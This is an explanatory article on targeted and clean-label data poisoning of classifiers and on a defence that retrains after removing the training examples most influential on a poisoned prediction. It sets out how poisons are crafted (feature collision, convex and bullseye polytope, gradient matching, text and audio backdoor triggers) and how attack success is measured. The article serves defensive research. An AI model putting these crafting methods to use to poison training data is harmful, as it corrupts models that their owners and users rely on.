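# Target-driven data sanitization: removing the training examples behind a poisoned prediction

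## Poisoned training data, chosen targets and the idea of removing examples

Target-driven data sanitization is a defence against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a machine-learning model by tampering with its training examples. The defence takes one wrong prediction, estimates how much each training example contributed to it, removes the examples with the highest estimates and retrains the model on the rest. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) introduced the method, and one of its experiments serves as a running example here.

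The model in that experiment is an image classifier, a program that takes a small photograph and returns one of five labels. It learns from 25,000 labelled photographs, 50 of which (0.2%) an attacker has altered. All 50 show dogs and are labelled "dog", and the attacker limited the changes to keep the pictures looking natural. The attacker chose the changes to make the classifier mislabel one particular photograph of a bird, which is not in the training set. After training, the classifier labels that bird a dog. Hammoudeh and Lowd repeated the attack with different birds and different poisons, and it worked in 91.4% of trials. The poisoned classifier labelled 87.0% of ordinary test photographs correctly.

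### How the classifier learns

A training set is a list of examples, each of them an input (here a photograph) paired with a label. The classifier is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose output depends on several million adjustable numbers called parameters. Training improves the parameters in small steps. At each step the training program draws a batch of examples and computes a loss for each one, a number that measures how badly the current parameters handle it. For classifiers the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. If the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 on a dog picture, the loss is about 0.01; if it gives only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. The program then computes the gradient, which records how fast the loss would rise as each parameter grows, and moves the parameters a little way in the opposite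 direction:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient over the batch

The learning rate sets the size of the step. In this simple form of training, an example changes the model only through its gradients, so we can look for the examples that pushed the network towards "dog" by examining their gradients.

The training program draws its batches in random order and often starts from random parameters. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, fixes both. Models trained on the same data with different seeds tend to have similar accuracy but still disagree about particular inputs. For a side experiment, Hammoudeh and Lowd selected photographs that their network got wrong in 10 to 20% of repeated trainings, with no attacker involved. One wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. Retraining, which means running the whole procedure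 again on a changed training set, is the direct way to find out what the model would have learned without certain examples. It takes a lot of computation, so a defender wants a good guess about which examples to leave out before starting.

*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), an overview of the field, distinguishes training from scratch, where the parameters begin at random values, from fine-tuning, where the user downloads a pretrained network and continues training it on new and usually smaller data. The bird classifier was fine-tuned. Hammoudeh and Lowd first trained it on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, leaving out birds and dogs, and then fine-tuned it on the other half with the poisons mixed in. An attacker who can get the same pretrained network can predict fairly well how the victim's model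 will process a picture, but has to guess if the model is trained from scratch.

The attacker aims at a position in feature space. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this term for the output of the layer just before the network's last one. That layer turns each picture into a list of numbers (2,048 in one of the attacked networks), and the last layer only draws flat boundaries between the classes. Two pictures that look quite different to a person can be close together in this space, and many attacks work by placing poisons near the target there.

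### Targets, labels and triggers

Early poisoning attacks were indiscriminate, meaning that they aimed to make the model worse at everything. In an example from Cinà and colleagues, swapping enough of the training labels for a classifier of dogs and parrots tilts the boundary between the two classes and increases errors overall. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) raised the error of a spam filter from 3% to 24% by adding 3% of poisoned data. But anyone who measures the filter's accuracy will notice an increase that large.

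Targeted poisoning changes a model's answers on particular inputs chosen by the attacker, without changing its general accuracy. Each such input is a target, and the wrong label the attacker wants for it is the adversarial label. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a competitor's emails to land in the spam folder. If the retailer made the whole filter fail, its owner would replace it. Surveys often describe general and targeted poisoning by the property each attacks. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) contrasts availability attacks, which lower a model's overall usefulness, with integrity attacks, which implant specific behaviour.

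An attacker who controls the labels can simply put the bird photograph itself into the training set with the label "dog", and the network will probably memorise it. A person who checks the labels would catch that at once. A clean-label attack alters only the pictures, so every label still looks correct. The attacker also needs no access to the labelling process. Shafahi and colleagues point out that it may be enough to leave the pictures on the web until somebody's data-collection program picks them up. Inspecting the pictures by eye offers little protection. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an earlier test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of such poisons.

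A backdoor requires the attacker to change the input at test time. The attacker trains the model to give the adversarial label to any input that carries a certain pattern, called the trigger. In a well-known demonstration that Cinà and colleagues describe, a yellow sticker made a traffic-sign classifier classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, so the attacker needs a way to put the sticker on the sign. Targeted poisoning in the narrow sense leaves the input unchanged, as with the bird photograph. It can therefore be used where the attacker cannot touch the input, for example at a staffed security desk with a face-recognition camera.

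Some attacks combine clean labels with triggers, and Han and colleagues test four of them. Researchers also use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest, and *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) gives backdoors as its example of targeted poisoning. Hammoudeh and Lowd cover both targeted poisoning and backdoors by treating a backdoor as an attack with many targets, one for each input that carries the trigger.

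### What the attacker and the defender know

A threat model states what each side knows and can do. Hammoudeh and Lowd assume an attacker who knows the pretrained parameters from which training starts and, where the attack can use them, the training settings and the clean part of the training set. Shafahi and colleagues assume a less informed attacker, who knows the network but has not seen the training data. Assuming a more informed attacker is safer when testing a defence, since real attackers will usually know less.

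The attacker still controls only a small share of the data and does not know the random seed, so the poisons have to work across many possible training runs. The share an attacker could realistically control depends on where the data comes from. Han and colleagues cite work by Carlini and others, who showed that somebody could have taken over 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images, by buying expired domain names that its index still pointed to. The 0.2% in the bird case is twenty times that share, although of a far smaller collection.

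The defender holds the whole training set, including the poisons, and controls the training, so they can save parameters during training and retrain later. The method cannot be used without that access, and Cinà and colleagues note that a company which outsources its training and does not control the data cannot sanitize it. The defender does not know which examples are poisons, how many there are, which attack produced them or which input is the target. Hammoudeh and Lowd also do not require any examples known to be clean. They require only a list of test inputs that the defender considers important enough to examine. Han and colleagues, whose defence does not start from a target, instead assume the defender has a few verified examples, by default 20 clean images and two confirmed poisons.

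The obvious check on a finished model is to measure its accuracy on test data kept out of training. If the accuracy is good, the model goes into use. A targeted attack passes this check almost by definition. The test set in the bird case holds 5,000 photographs, so one changed answer shifts accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points, and the target need not be in the test set. Ordinary variation between models is larger than that. Han and colleagues trained undefended models on 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 for each attack setting, and accuracy within a setting had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.09 percentage points. One picture in their test set of 10,000 accounts for 0.01 points. Shafahi and colleagues ran 1,099 attacks on a classifier of dogs and fish, and its accuracy of 99.5% fell by 0.2 points on average and 0.4 at worst. A backdoor also passes the check, because clean test data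 does not contain its trigger.

If anyone discovers such an attack, it will probably be by noticing the wrong prediction on the target. Cinà and colleagues open their overview with a customer who phones a supplier to ask why its promotional emails have stopped, and learns that they have been going to the spam folder.

### How much to remove

Data sanitization means removing suspected poisons from the training set. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists it as a dominant strategy among defences that act before training. Koh and colleagues describe the ordinary version, in which the defender fits an anomaly detector to the whole training set, including any poisons, and uses it to score how unusual each example looks. The score may be the example's distance from its class average, its distance to its nearest neighbours, or its loss under a model trained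 on the whole set. The defender then discards the examples that score above a chosen threshold, such as the most anomalous 5% of each class, and trains on the rest.

It is hard to set the threshold for removal. The 5% rule would remove 1,250 photographs from the bird classifier's data. Even if these included all 50 poisons, 1,200 would be clean, or 24 for every poison. A 0.2% cut would remove exactly the poisons, but only if the score ranked all 50 at the very top, and the defender cannot know that 50 is the right number. Hammoudeh and Lowd call this a pitfall common to existing sanitization defences: a strict filter reduces the model's accuracy, and a lenient one leaves enough poison for the attack to succeed. Han and colleagues' experiments include a clear case of a filter that was too lenient. They used an earlier method, Meta-Sift, to discard the 1,000 most suspect of 50,000 images. In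 one setting it caught about 59 of the 500 poisons, and the attack still succeeded in 60% of trials.

A better anomaly score would help, but an attacker can design poisons to evade that too. Koh and colleagues found that poisons need not look anomalous. Poisons placed close together have near neighbours, so they can evade a detector that flags isolated points. Well-chosen poisons also have low loss, so they can evade a detector that flags examples the model fits badly. The attacks they tested were indiscriminate and the models were linear, far simpler than the bird classifier. Still, changing one answer requires a smaller change to the model than degrading it everywhere, so there is little reason to expect the poisons in a targeted attack to stand out more.

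Hammoudeh and Lowd's defense starts once somebody has noticed the wrong prediction, in this case the bird labeled "dog". The attacker has only 50 examples among 25,000, so those examples can change the bird's label only if they have an unusually large influence on it. The defender therefore ranks the training set by estimated influence on this prediction alone, removes the highest-ranked examples, retrains and checks the bird again, repeating until the label is no longer "dog". In the bird experiments this removed 0.04% of the clean photographs, about ten of them, and accuracy stayed at 87.0%. The stopping rule guarantees that the attack fails on the examined target once the procedure finishes, so the method should be judged by how much clean data and accuracy the defender loses. It requires a known target and influence estimates good enough to rank the poisons near the top.

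Han and colleagues set three aims for any such defence. The retrained model must no longer give the target the adversarial label, its accuracy should be close to what training on the original clean data would have achieved, and the defender should have discarded few examples. Discarding nearly everything achieves the first aim but fails the other two. The first aim doesn't require the correct label, so the defence still succeeds if a bird goes from "dog" to some other wrong label.

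The third condition is needed because accuracy often hardly falls when training data is lost. Han and colleagues compared their own method with an earlier one, EPIC, on the same attack, and both brought its success rate down to 5%. Their method removed about 897 images on average and EPIC about 20,174, some 40% of the training set, yet the accuracies were 89.9% and 87.9%. Average accuracy over common cases can stay fairly steady while the model gets worse at rare ones. Hammoudeh and Lowd list the ability to learn an unusual case from one or two examples among the strengths of deep networks, and a defender who deletes thousands of images is likely to delete some of those examples.

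## How a few poisoned examples change one prediction

An attacker who wants a classifier to label a bird "dog" has to solve one optimization problem wrapped around another. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, write it in a form that comes to this:

choose the poisons to minimise loss(target, adversarial label; w*),
where w* = the parameters that minimise the training loss on the whole training set, poisons included

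The victim solves the inner problem, finding w*, by training the model in the ordinary way. The attacker works on the outer problem but can change only the poisons, which affect the target only through training. To improve a poison step by step, the attacker would need to know how a small change in one pixel of one dog photograph changes the finished model's answer on the bird, which means following that change through every step of training. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) note in *Witches' Brew* that researchers have done this directly for simple models such as logistic regression, but that the calculation is infeasible for deep networks.

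Attackers therefore replace the inner problem with one that takes less computation. The attack in *MetaPoison* (2020) simulates a few steps of training instead of all of them. It was the first clean-label attack to succeed on deep networks trained from scratch, after an earlier group had concluded that neural networks resist poisoning better than other models do. Geiping and colleagues calculate that preparing one such attack still takes as much computation as 8,893 epochs of normal training, where an epoch is one pass through the training set. Most other attacks skip the simulation and rely on a guess about what will make training go wrong for the target. That guess determines which models the attack works on and what trace the attack leaves in the data.

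### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues guessed that a training picture lying almost on top of the target in feature space would carry the target along with it. They call this a feature collision. The attacker takes a target bird t and an ordinary dog photograph b, the base, and searches for a picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the list of numbers that represents x in feature space, and the double bars measure distance. The first term moves the poison towards the bird in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to the dog photograph, so that a person still sees a dog and labels it as one. β sets the balance between the two terms. Both can be small at once because small, well-chosen changes to the pixels can move a picture a long way in feature space.

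Many users fine-tune a model by freezing the layers that compute f, called the feature extractor, and training only the last layer. The poison then stays fixed in feature space, and training moves only the boundary between the classes. The poison is labeled "dog" but sits among the birds, so training turns the boundary until the poison is on the dog side, and the target next to it usually ends up there too. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments with dogs and fish, the boundary turned by 23 degrees on average, and a single poison among 1,801 training pictures changed the target's predicted label every time.

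That result depended on a favourable setting. The last layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training pictures, so it could fit every picture, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting 100% success elsewhere. In Han and colleagues' 2026 experiments on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisons among 50,000 pictures, feature collision succeeded in only 15 to 35% of trials.

The attack gets harder still when the user also retrains the feature extractor. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with one poison, a frog picture whose features nearly matched those of a target airplane. Retraining changed the early layers until the poison's features were again close to those of other frogs, while the airplane's features stayed where they were and the decision boundary hardly moved. Training on the poison had corrected the flaw in the network's representation of pictures that the poison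 exploited.

To get around this, they used about 50 poisons made from different base pictures and blended the target into each one at 30% opacity. It is hard for a network to find features that separate the target from all 50, so retraining tends to move the target into the poisons' class. This worked about 60% of the time for birds and dogs, but it also left an outline of the bird in every poison.

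Such outlines can appear even when nobody blends them in. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) used several networks at once to make collision poisons from pictures of hooks and attack a picture of a fish. One poison showed a fish's tail, and another showed almost a whole fish. They attribute this to the poison having to match the target on hundreds or thousands of feature values in every network, which often leads the search to add the target to the picture.

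### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also requires the attacker to know the victim's extractor fairly precisely. Two networks trained on the same data represent pictures differently, so a poison that lies on top of the target in one may lie some distance from it in the other. Zhu and colleagues therefore used several poisons and placed them around the target. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them all, so for three points it is a filled triangle. They call the hull of the poisons a convex polytope, and they prove that any linear classifier that gives all the poisons their label must also give that label to a target inside the hull.

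A small example shows why. Suppose feature space has just two coordinates. The target bird is at (3, 0.6), and three poisoned dog pictures are at A = (0, 0), B = (6, 0) and C = (3, 6). The target lies inside the triangle, which means that it is a weighted average of the corners:

0.45 × A + 0.45 × B + 0.1 × C = (3, 0.6)

A linear last layer gives each point (x, y) a score made of a multiple of x, a multiple of y and a constant. It labels the point "dog" if the score is positive and "bird" if it is negative. Because the score is linear and the averaging weights add up to 1, the target's score is the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. With the score 2y − x + 7, for instance, A gets 7, B gets 1 and C gets 16, so the target gets 0.45 × 7 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × 16 = 5.2. An average of positive numbers is positive, so a last layer can label the target "bird" only if it also labels at least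 one poison "bird". For example, the score y − 1 gives the target −0.4, but it also gives A and B −1 each, and training adjusts the layer to remove such errors.

Placing a poison close to the target gives no such guarantee. A collision poison at (3, 0.9) would be only 0.3 away from the target, while A, B and C are all more than ten times as far away. Yet the score y − 0.75 separates the collision poison from the target, giving +0.15 for the poison and −0.15 for the target. The hull argument also holds for more than two classes, because "dog" then has to beat every other label in a linear comparison, and averaging preserves each comparison. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the target is outside the hull, some linear classifier will label all the poisons "dog" and the target something else.

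The guarantee depends on two conditions that often fail in practice. First, the model has to classify the poisons under their own label. In one later set of tests, with five poisons per attack, the victims' models did this for only 84% of the poisons. Second, the target has to be inside the hull in the victim's feature space. Real feature spaces have hundreds of dimensions or more, and five points span at most four of them, so the target will almost always be slightly outside the hull in a network the attacker has not seen. Zhu and colleagues argue that being near the hull is usually enough, and that the space near a hull is larger than the space near a single point.

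The poisons can be far from the target, so the pictures show almost no sign of it. Hammoudeh and Lowd used this attack to make the 50 dog photographs in the bird experiment.

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, found a weakness in the search for the poisons. The search minimises the distance from the target to the hull, which is zero once the target is anywhere inside, so the target tends to end up near an edge. In the example above, the target is 0.6 above the bottom of the triangle. If the victim's network places it one unit lower, at (3, −0.4), it falls outside, and the score y + 0.2 now labels all three poisons "dog" and the target "bird".

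Their attack, bullseye polytope, gives each of its k poisons a fixed weight of 1/k, so their average has to land on the target. In the example, the attacker could do this by moving all three poisons down by 1.4, and the target could then move by one unit and still be inside. To check that centring caused the improvement, Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of fixed but uneven weights. The attack generally succeeded more often when the weights were more even. Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the search, which cut the average time for an attack on a frozen extractor from 1,002 minutes to 47.

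Researchers have chosen which of these attacks to keep testing based on speed. Xu and colleagues left out convex polytope because one attack took over an hour on their hardware, while bullseye polytope took 100 seconds. Han and colleagues tested bullseye polytope on pretrained networks whose feature extractor the attacker knew, and it succeeded in 95 to 100% of trials on CIFAR-10.

### When the extractor changes

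The hull argument applies only to the last layer. It assumes that the features of the poisons and the target stay fixed while that layer trains, as they do when the feature extractor is frozen. Zhu and colleagues found that an attack on the last layer's features almost never worked once the victim retrained the whole network. When they instead surrounded the target at several layers at once, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time against the architectures they had used to make the poisons, but rarely against a very different one.

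Attacking a model trained from scratch is harder still, because the attacker does not know the extractor's initial weights. Geiping and colleagues tested the earlier objectives in this setting. Bullseye polytope succeeded in 79% of trials on a six-layer network but 4% on an 18-layer one, and feature collision fell from 53% to 1%. However, Han and colleagues report 30% success for bullseye polytope against a different network trained from scratch on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. These attacks can therefore sometimes succeed without the frozen extractor that makes them dependable.

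### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues' own attack relies on gradients rather than positions in feature space. They start from a crude attack, which adds the picture of the bird to the training data with the label "dog". At each step of training, the gradient of that mislabelled example would move the parameters towards the wrong answer. An attacker who cannot insert the example can still try to reproduce its gradient by altering correctly labelled dog pictures until their gradients add up to one that points the same way.

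The attack measures the match by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The attacker minimises

1 − cosine similarity(gradient of the target with the adversarial label, sum of the poisons' gradients)

Suppose a model has two parameters, the target's gradient is (3, 4) and the poisons' gradients add up to (4, 3). The dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A training step against the poisons' gradient with a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the target's loss under the label "dog" by about 0.01 × 24 = 0.24. The step makes the model more likely to label the bird "dog", even though the victim is only fitting dog pictures. Geiping and colleagues match the gradients' directions and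 ignore their lengths, which vary enormously during training.

They also prove that if the overall training gradient stays aligned with the target's and the steps are small enough, every step reduces the target's loss under the wrong label. This is hard to achieve because the alignment has to last throughout training, but the attacker arranges it for only one set of parameters, taken from a network trained on clean data. It may not carry over to the parameters the victim's network has during training. When Geiping and colleagues tracked the similarity between the two gradients in an 18-layer network, it stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data. In a network trained on clean data, it turned negative after the early phase, which means that ordinary examples were raising the target's loss under the wrong label and the poisons had to overcome that effect.

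The gradient covers the parameters of every layer, so the attack does not need a frozen extractor. It succeeded in 90% of trials on the 18-layer network, compared with 4% for bullseye polytope. In recent replications, Han and colleagues report success rates of 75 to 100% on CIFAR-10, depending on how much the attacker may change each pixel, and Xu and colleagues report an average of 79%, with large differences between targets.

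Gradient-matching poisons are much harder for a conventional filter to find. Geiping and colleagues found that the poisons were distributed in feature space like clean pictures from the same class, with no cluster around the target. One defence that Han and colleagues tested, Deep k-NN, removes a picture when its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours in feature space. It caught 13 to 44% of the bullseye poisons but only 4 to 11% of the gradient-matching ones.

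The defence EPIC, which drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest, caught about 60 of the 500 poisons. Removing the same number of pictures at random would have caught around 200. This may be because the attack gives the poisons' gradients a common direction, so they are unlikely to look isolated. The attack still mostly failed after EPIC, so a filter can apparently disrupt it without finding most of the poisons.

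### Text and triggers

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, poisoned a film review classifier so that it would label negative sentences as positive when they named a particular James Bond film. The poisoned training sentences never mention the film; one example is "J flows brilliant is great". To craft them, the researchers approximated the effect of training on the poisons with a single training step. Fifty poisons among some 67,000 training examples changed the prediction on 49% of negative test sentences naming the film. The poisons are often not fluent English, but neither are many real reviews, and ranking sentences by how improbable they were under a language model placed only 18 of the 50 in the top 9%. Ranking them by distance from the misclassified reviews in feature space worked better, but finding 42 poisons still meant checking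 1,555 of 6,970 candidates. Before poisoning, many of the poisons were further from those reviews than ordinary sentences were, so feature collision cannot be the whole explanation.

In a backdoor attack, the trigger and the adversarial label occur together in many training examples, and the network learns to associate them. In a speech attack that Hammoudeh and Lowd tested, a short burst of white noise at the start of a recording makes the model classify a spoken digit as the next one up. Deep networks readily learn simple patterns like this, a tendency known as shortcut learning, and they often fit the poisoned examples with especially high confidence. When Han and colleagues tested four clean-label backdoors with 1% of the training set poisoned, the trigger produced the adversarial label on 90 to 94% of test images. The pattern that the poisons share may be as small as a single altered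 pixel.

### Why the poisons must be influential

A filter built to detect one of these traces can miss other attacks. Outlines of the target are visible in many collision poisons but almost absent from polytope poisons, and gradient matching also avoids the cluster in feature space. Hammoudeh and Lowd's defence instead searches for the large influence that a few poisons need to change the target's label, which is harder for the attacker to remove.

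The bird experiment, with 50 poisons and 24,950 clean photographs, allows a rough calculation. Suppose that each training example raises or lowers the bird's score for "dog" by a fixed amount, and that the clean photographs together lower it by 100 points. To outweigh them, the poisons must add more than 100 points in total, or more than 2 each on average. The clean photographs subtract only 0.004 each on average, so a poison needs about 500 times the effect of the average clean example. Real influences do not simply add up, and the average hides a lot of cancellation, since some clean dogs raise the score and many clean birds lower it. A few clean photographs may therefore have quite a large influence. But Hammoudeh and Lowd found that an ordinary prediction typically has many weak influences and few very strong ones, while a target has an unusual number of strong ones.

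The poisons have this influence as a group. Removing one of the 50 may change nothing, because the other 49 still outweigh the clean data. Removing a large share of them can be enough, so a defender can stop the attack without finding every poison. In Han and colleagues' test on Tiny ImageNet, their defence removed about half of the 250 poisons and the attack's success rate fell from 30% to 10%, although this was a change from only six successes to two in 20 trials.

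Another defense is differentially private training, which adds noise to the gradients so that no single example can affect the model much. Geiping and colleagues found that it weakens gradient matching, but getting the attack's success rate below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points, because the clean examples lose influence too.

The poisons' influence may not be visible in the finished model. By the end of training, the network may fit the poisons so well that their gradients are close to zero. An attacker can also design poisons to look harmless at that stage. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that the poisons must still align with the target at some point during training, or they could not have changed its predicted label.

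The argument is weaker for some targets than for others. If the clean model almost labels a bird "dog", the poisons need only a little influence to change the prediction, so they need not stand out much from the clean data. Shafahi and colleagues' attack on fully retrained networks succeeded on 70% of the airplanes that the network was least sure about, compared with 53% of airplanes chosen at random. An attacker who can insert more poisons can also give each one less influence for the same total effect, but must then control more of the training set.

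## Measuring attack success target by target

An attack on one target succeeds when the trained model gives that target the adversarial label. This is stricter than only requiring the model to get the target wrong. Geiping and colleagues count successes this way, and they note that the model usually stops predicting the correct label before it starts predicting the adversarial one, so counting every mislabelling would give higher success rates.

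In one of their tests, the measured success rate depended heavily on the definition of success. They poisoned ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and uploaded it to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains models without revealing how. The adversarial label was among the top five answers in all five models the service trained, but it came first in only one, so under the strict definition the attack succeeded once in five runs.

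### Three rates with one name

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed, and researchers use the name for three different shares.

To measure an ASR over targets, the experimenter uses a new target and new poisons in every trial and usually trains one model per trial. The 91.4% in the bird experiment is this kind of rate. To measure an ASR over seeds, the experimenter keeps one target and one poisoned training set and retrains with different random seeds. The same poisons may work in one run and fail in the next, because the seed also changes the random crops and flips (data augmentation) that many training programs apply to images. An ASR over triggered inputs applies to backdoor attacks. Han and colleagues add the trigger to the 9,000 test images outside the adversarial class and count how many the model puts into that class.

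Attacks with the same ASR can pose quite different threats. Suppose that one attack always works on five birds out of ten and never on the other five, while another works on each of the ten birds in half of training runs. Both have an ASR of 50% over targets. The first attack is reliable against five birds and harmless to the rest, whereas the second puts all ten at risk without being reliable against any of them. One training run per bird isn't enough to distinguish the two attacks, but eight would be.

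A backdoor ASR of 40%, by contrast, means that the trigger works on about 3,600 of the 9,000 images. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper about tests that try to make AI systems misbehave, argues that two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity. Its example is a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, a mismatch that a larger sample would not fix.

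### The common benchmark

Current test protocols for these attacks go back to *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), which found that earlier papers had tested their attacks under conditions too different to compare. The original experiments used 30 trials for feature collision and 50 for convex polytope, mostly with one fixed pair of classes each, such as frogs and airplanes.

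They first reran several attacks under roughly the original conditions, but with 100 trials and randomly drawn classes. Feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials, and they then changed one condition at a time. The rate fell to 51% when they trained the network with data augmentation and the most common training algorithm, to 7% when they limited the change in each pixel to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, and to 4% when they replaced the small, older network with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network. Mirroring the target photograph at test time also cut the rate to 7%. This matters to an attacker who wants a model to misread a physical object, because the attacker cannot know exactly how the camera will see it.

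The choice of classes affected success rates less than their wording suggests. They write that the rates "change dramatically" when the classes are random, but they report 80% against 92% for feature collision and 83% against 88% for convex polytope. The second difference is about the size of its standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value.

Attack success can also differ between datasets of different sizes when the poisoned share is the same. With 1% of the data poisoned, the convex polytope attack succeeded every time with 5 poisons among 500 images, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. The success rate of feature collision rose from 46% to 78% between the same two settings.

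Their benchmark therefore uses a seeded random draw to choose the targets from the test set and the images to alter from the training set, so every attack faces the same cases. The limit of 8 brightness levels applies throughout. In the transfer test on CIFAR-10, the user freezes a pretrained feature extractor and trains the last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisons. In the other test, the user trains from scratch on the full 50,000 images with 500 poisons. Each figure below comes from at least 100 trials.

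| Attack | Transfer, attacker knows the extractor | Transfer, attacker does not | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The 26% is an average over three networks. Gradient matching succeeded in 45% of trials on ResNet-18, the network used to make the poisons, in 25% on a second network, and in 8% on a third.

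Results can differ even when papers share a protocol. Han and colleagues follow this benchmark, and with the same pixel limit and ResNet-18 they report 75% for gradient matching, or 15 successes in 20 trials. If the true rate were 45%, a result that high would occur in fewer than one in a hundred experiments, so some detail of the training or the attack probably differs. Researchers testing a defence therefore have to measure the undefended ASR in their own set-up rather than take it from an earlier paper.

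### What the average hides

Xu and colleagues object to averaging over random targets at all. They used gradient matching to attack the first 100 test images of planes in CIFAR-10 with all nine possible adversarial labels, which makes 900 combinations of target and label. They ran eight trials of each combination with 1% of the training set poisoned. The mean ASR was 78.94%. The attack succeeded in all eight trials for 58.67% of the combinations, and in three or fewer (under 40%) for 17.44%.

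Chance cannot explain this spread. If every combination had the same true rate of 79%, about 15% of them would succeed all eight times, and only about 1%, or 12 of the 900, would succeed three times or fewer. So the combinations differ in difficulty, and 79% describes few of them well.

An evaluator or defender would like to know the difficult targets in advance, and Xu and colleagues propose four measures that require no attack. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is based on how consistently clean models classify the target during training:

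EPA = correct predictions of the target ÷ (training runs × epochs)

For CIFAR-10, they trained 100 clean models for 40 epochs each and checked each model's prediction for the target after every epoch, which gives 4,000 predictions per image. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on one picture of a car with an EPA of 0.9988, and 90% of the time on a second with an EPA of 0.6775.

Calculating EPA requires the true label. The dominant prediction score (DPS) instead measures the share of predictions that went to the most frequent label, whether or not it is correct. That label was correct for 99.55% of the fifth of test images with the highest DPS, but for only 80% of all test images. An image that clean models consistently mislabel gets a high DPS and a low EPA.

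The other two measures depend on the adversarial label as well as on the target. Poisoning distance, written δ, is the smallest single training step that would change a clean model's answer to the adversarial label:

δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the parameters w − ηg give the target the adversarial label

Here w is the clean parameters and g is the gradient of the loss on the target with the adversarial label. Suppose the score for "bird" leads the score for "dog" by 2 points, and a step of size 1 would close a gap of 20 points. Then δ is 0.1. In a real network the scores do not change in proportion to the step, so Xu and colleagues find δ by doubling the step until the label changes and then repeatedly halving the range. The search takes about a second for all nine labels.

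The budget bound, written τ, estimates the smallest share of poisoned data that could hold a model at the parameters which that step produces. Ordinary training on the clean data would pull the model away from there, and the poisons have to cancel the pull:

τ = (w′ · average clean gradient at w′) ÷ a constant set by the number of classes, or 0 if this is negative

where w′ stands for the parameters after the step and the dot for the dot product. The bound holds for that one set of parameters. Some other parameters might also give the bird the label "dog" and need fewer poisons, so τ is better read as a relative score than as a safe minimum.

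### How well the measures predict difficulty

Xu and colleagues ran 72,000 attacks on the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each of ten classes. For planes, the ASR was 47.28% in the high group and 93.83% in the low group. They report that the high group had the lower ASR in every class, but the gap can be small. In a separate test on dogs, the ASR was 96% in the high group and 99% in the low group when 1% of the data was poisoned. When they reduced the poisons to 0.1%, the gap widened, with an ASR of 26% in the high group and 66% in the low group. Adding poisons did not make difficult targets easy. On ten high-EPA images, increasing the poisons from 1% of the data to 5% raised the ASR from 64% to 73%.

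A model's confidence at the end of training is no substitute for EPA. For one pair of classes, the ASR was 47% for images with very high EPA and 91% for images with somewhat lower EPA, yet both groups had an average final confidence above 99.8% in the correct label.

Comparing extremes makes EPA look more useful than it is for an ordinary image. On 200 randomly chosen planes, the correlation between EPA and ASR under gradient matching was only −0.144; for DPS it was −0.095. A correlation of −0.144 accounts for about 2% of the variation in ASR and, with 200 images, is barely distinguishable from zero. The correlations are probably weak partly because gradient matching succeeds every time on so many planes that little variation is left to predict. Under bullseye polytope, EPA correlated more strongly with ASR, at −0.511.

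EPA failed to predict attack success on Tiny ImageNet. For one adversarial label, gradient matching succeeded in 66% of trials on high-EPA images, 84% on medium-EPA images and 25% on low-EPA images, roughly the reverse of the expected order. Xu and colleagues think the models had learned too little from 500 images per class for their changing predictions to be informative. They also used only eight clean runs on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 100 on CIFAR-10.

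Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest adversarial labels for each of the ten classes. δ and τ each differed between the two labels in the expected direction for eight classes, but both differed in the opposite direction for horses.

Xu and colleagues conclude that evaluators should report ASR on the hardest targets, since an attack that works only on easy ones is a lesser threat. This makes sense when the attacker cannot choose the target, as in Geiping and colleagues' example of a smuggler who needs a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag. But an attacker who needs only one of a hundred spam emails to get through can compute the same measures and choose the easiest. Easy targets matter at least as much when testing a defence, because poisons that need little influence may be harder to find.

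### Targets that are already wrong

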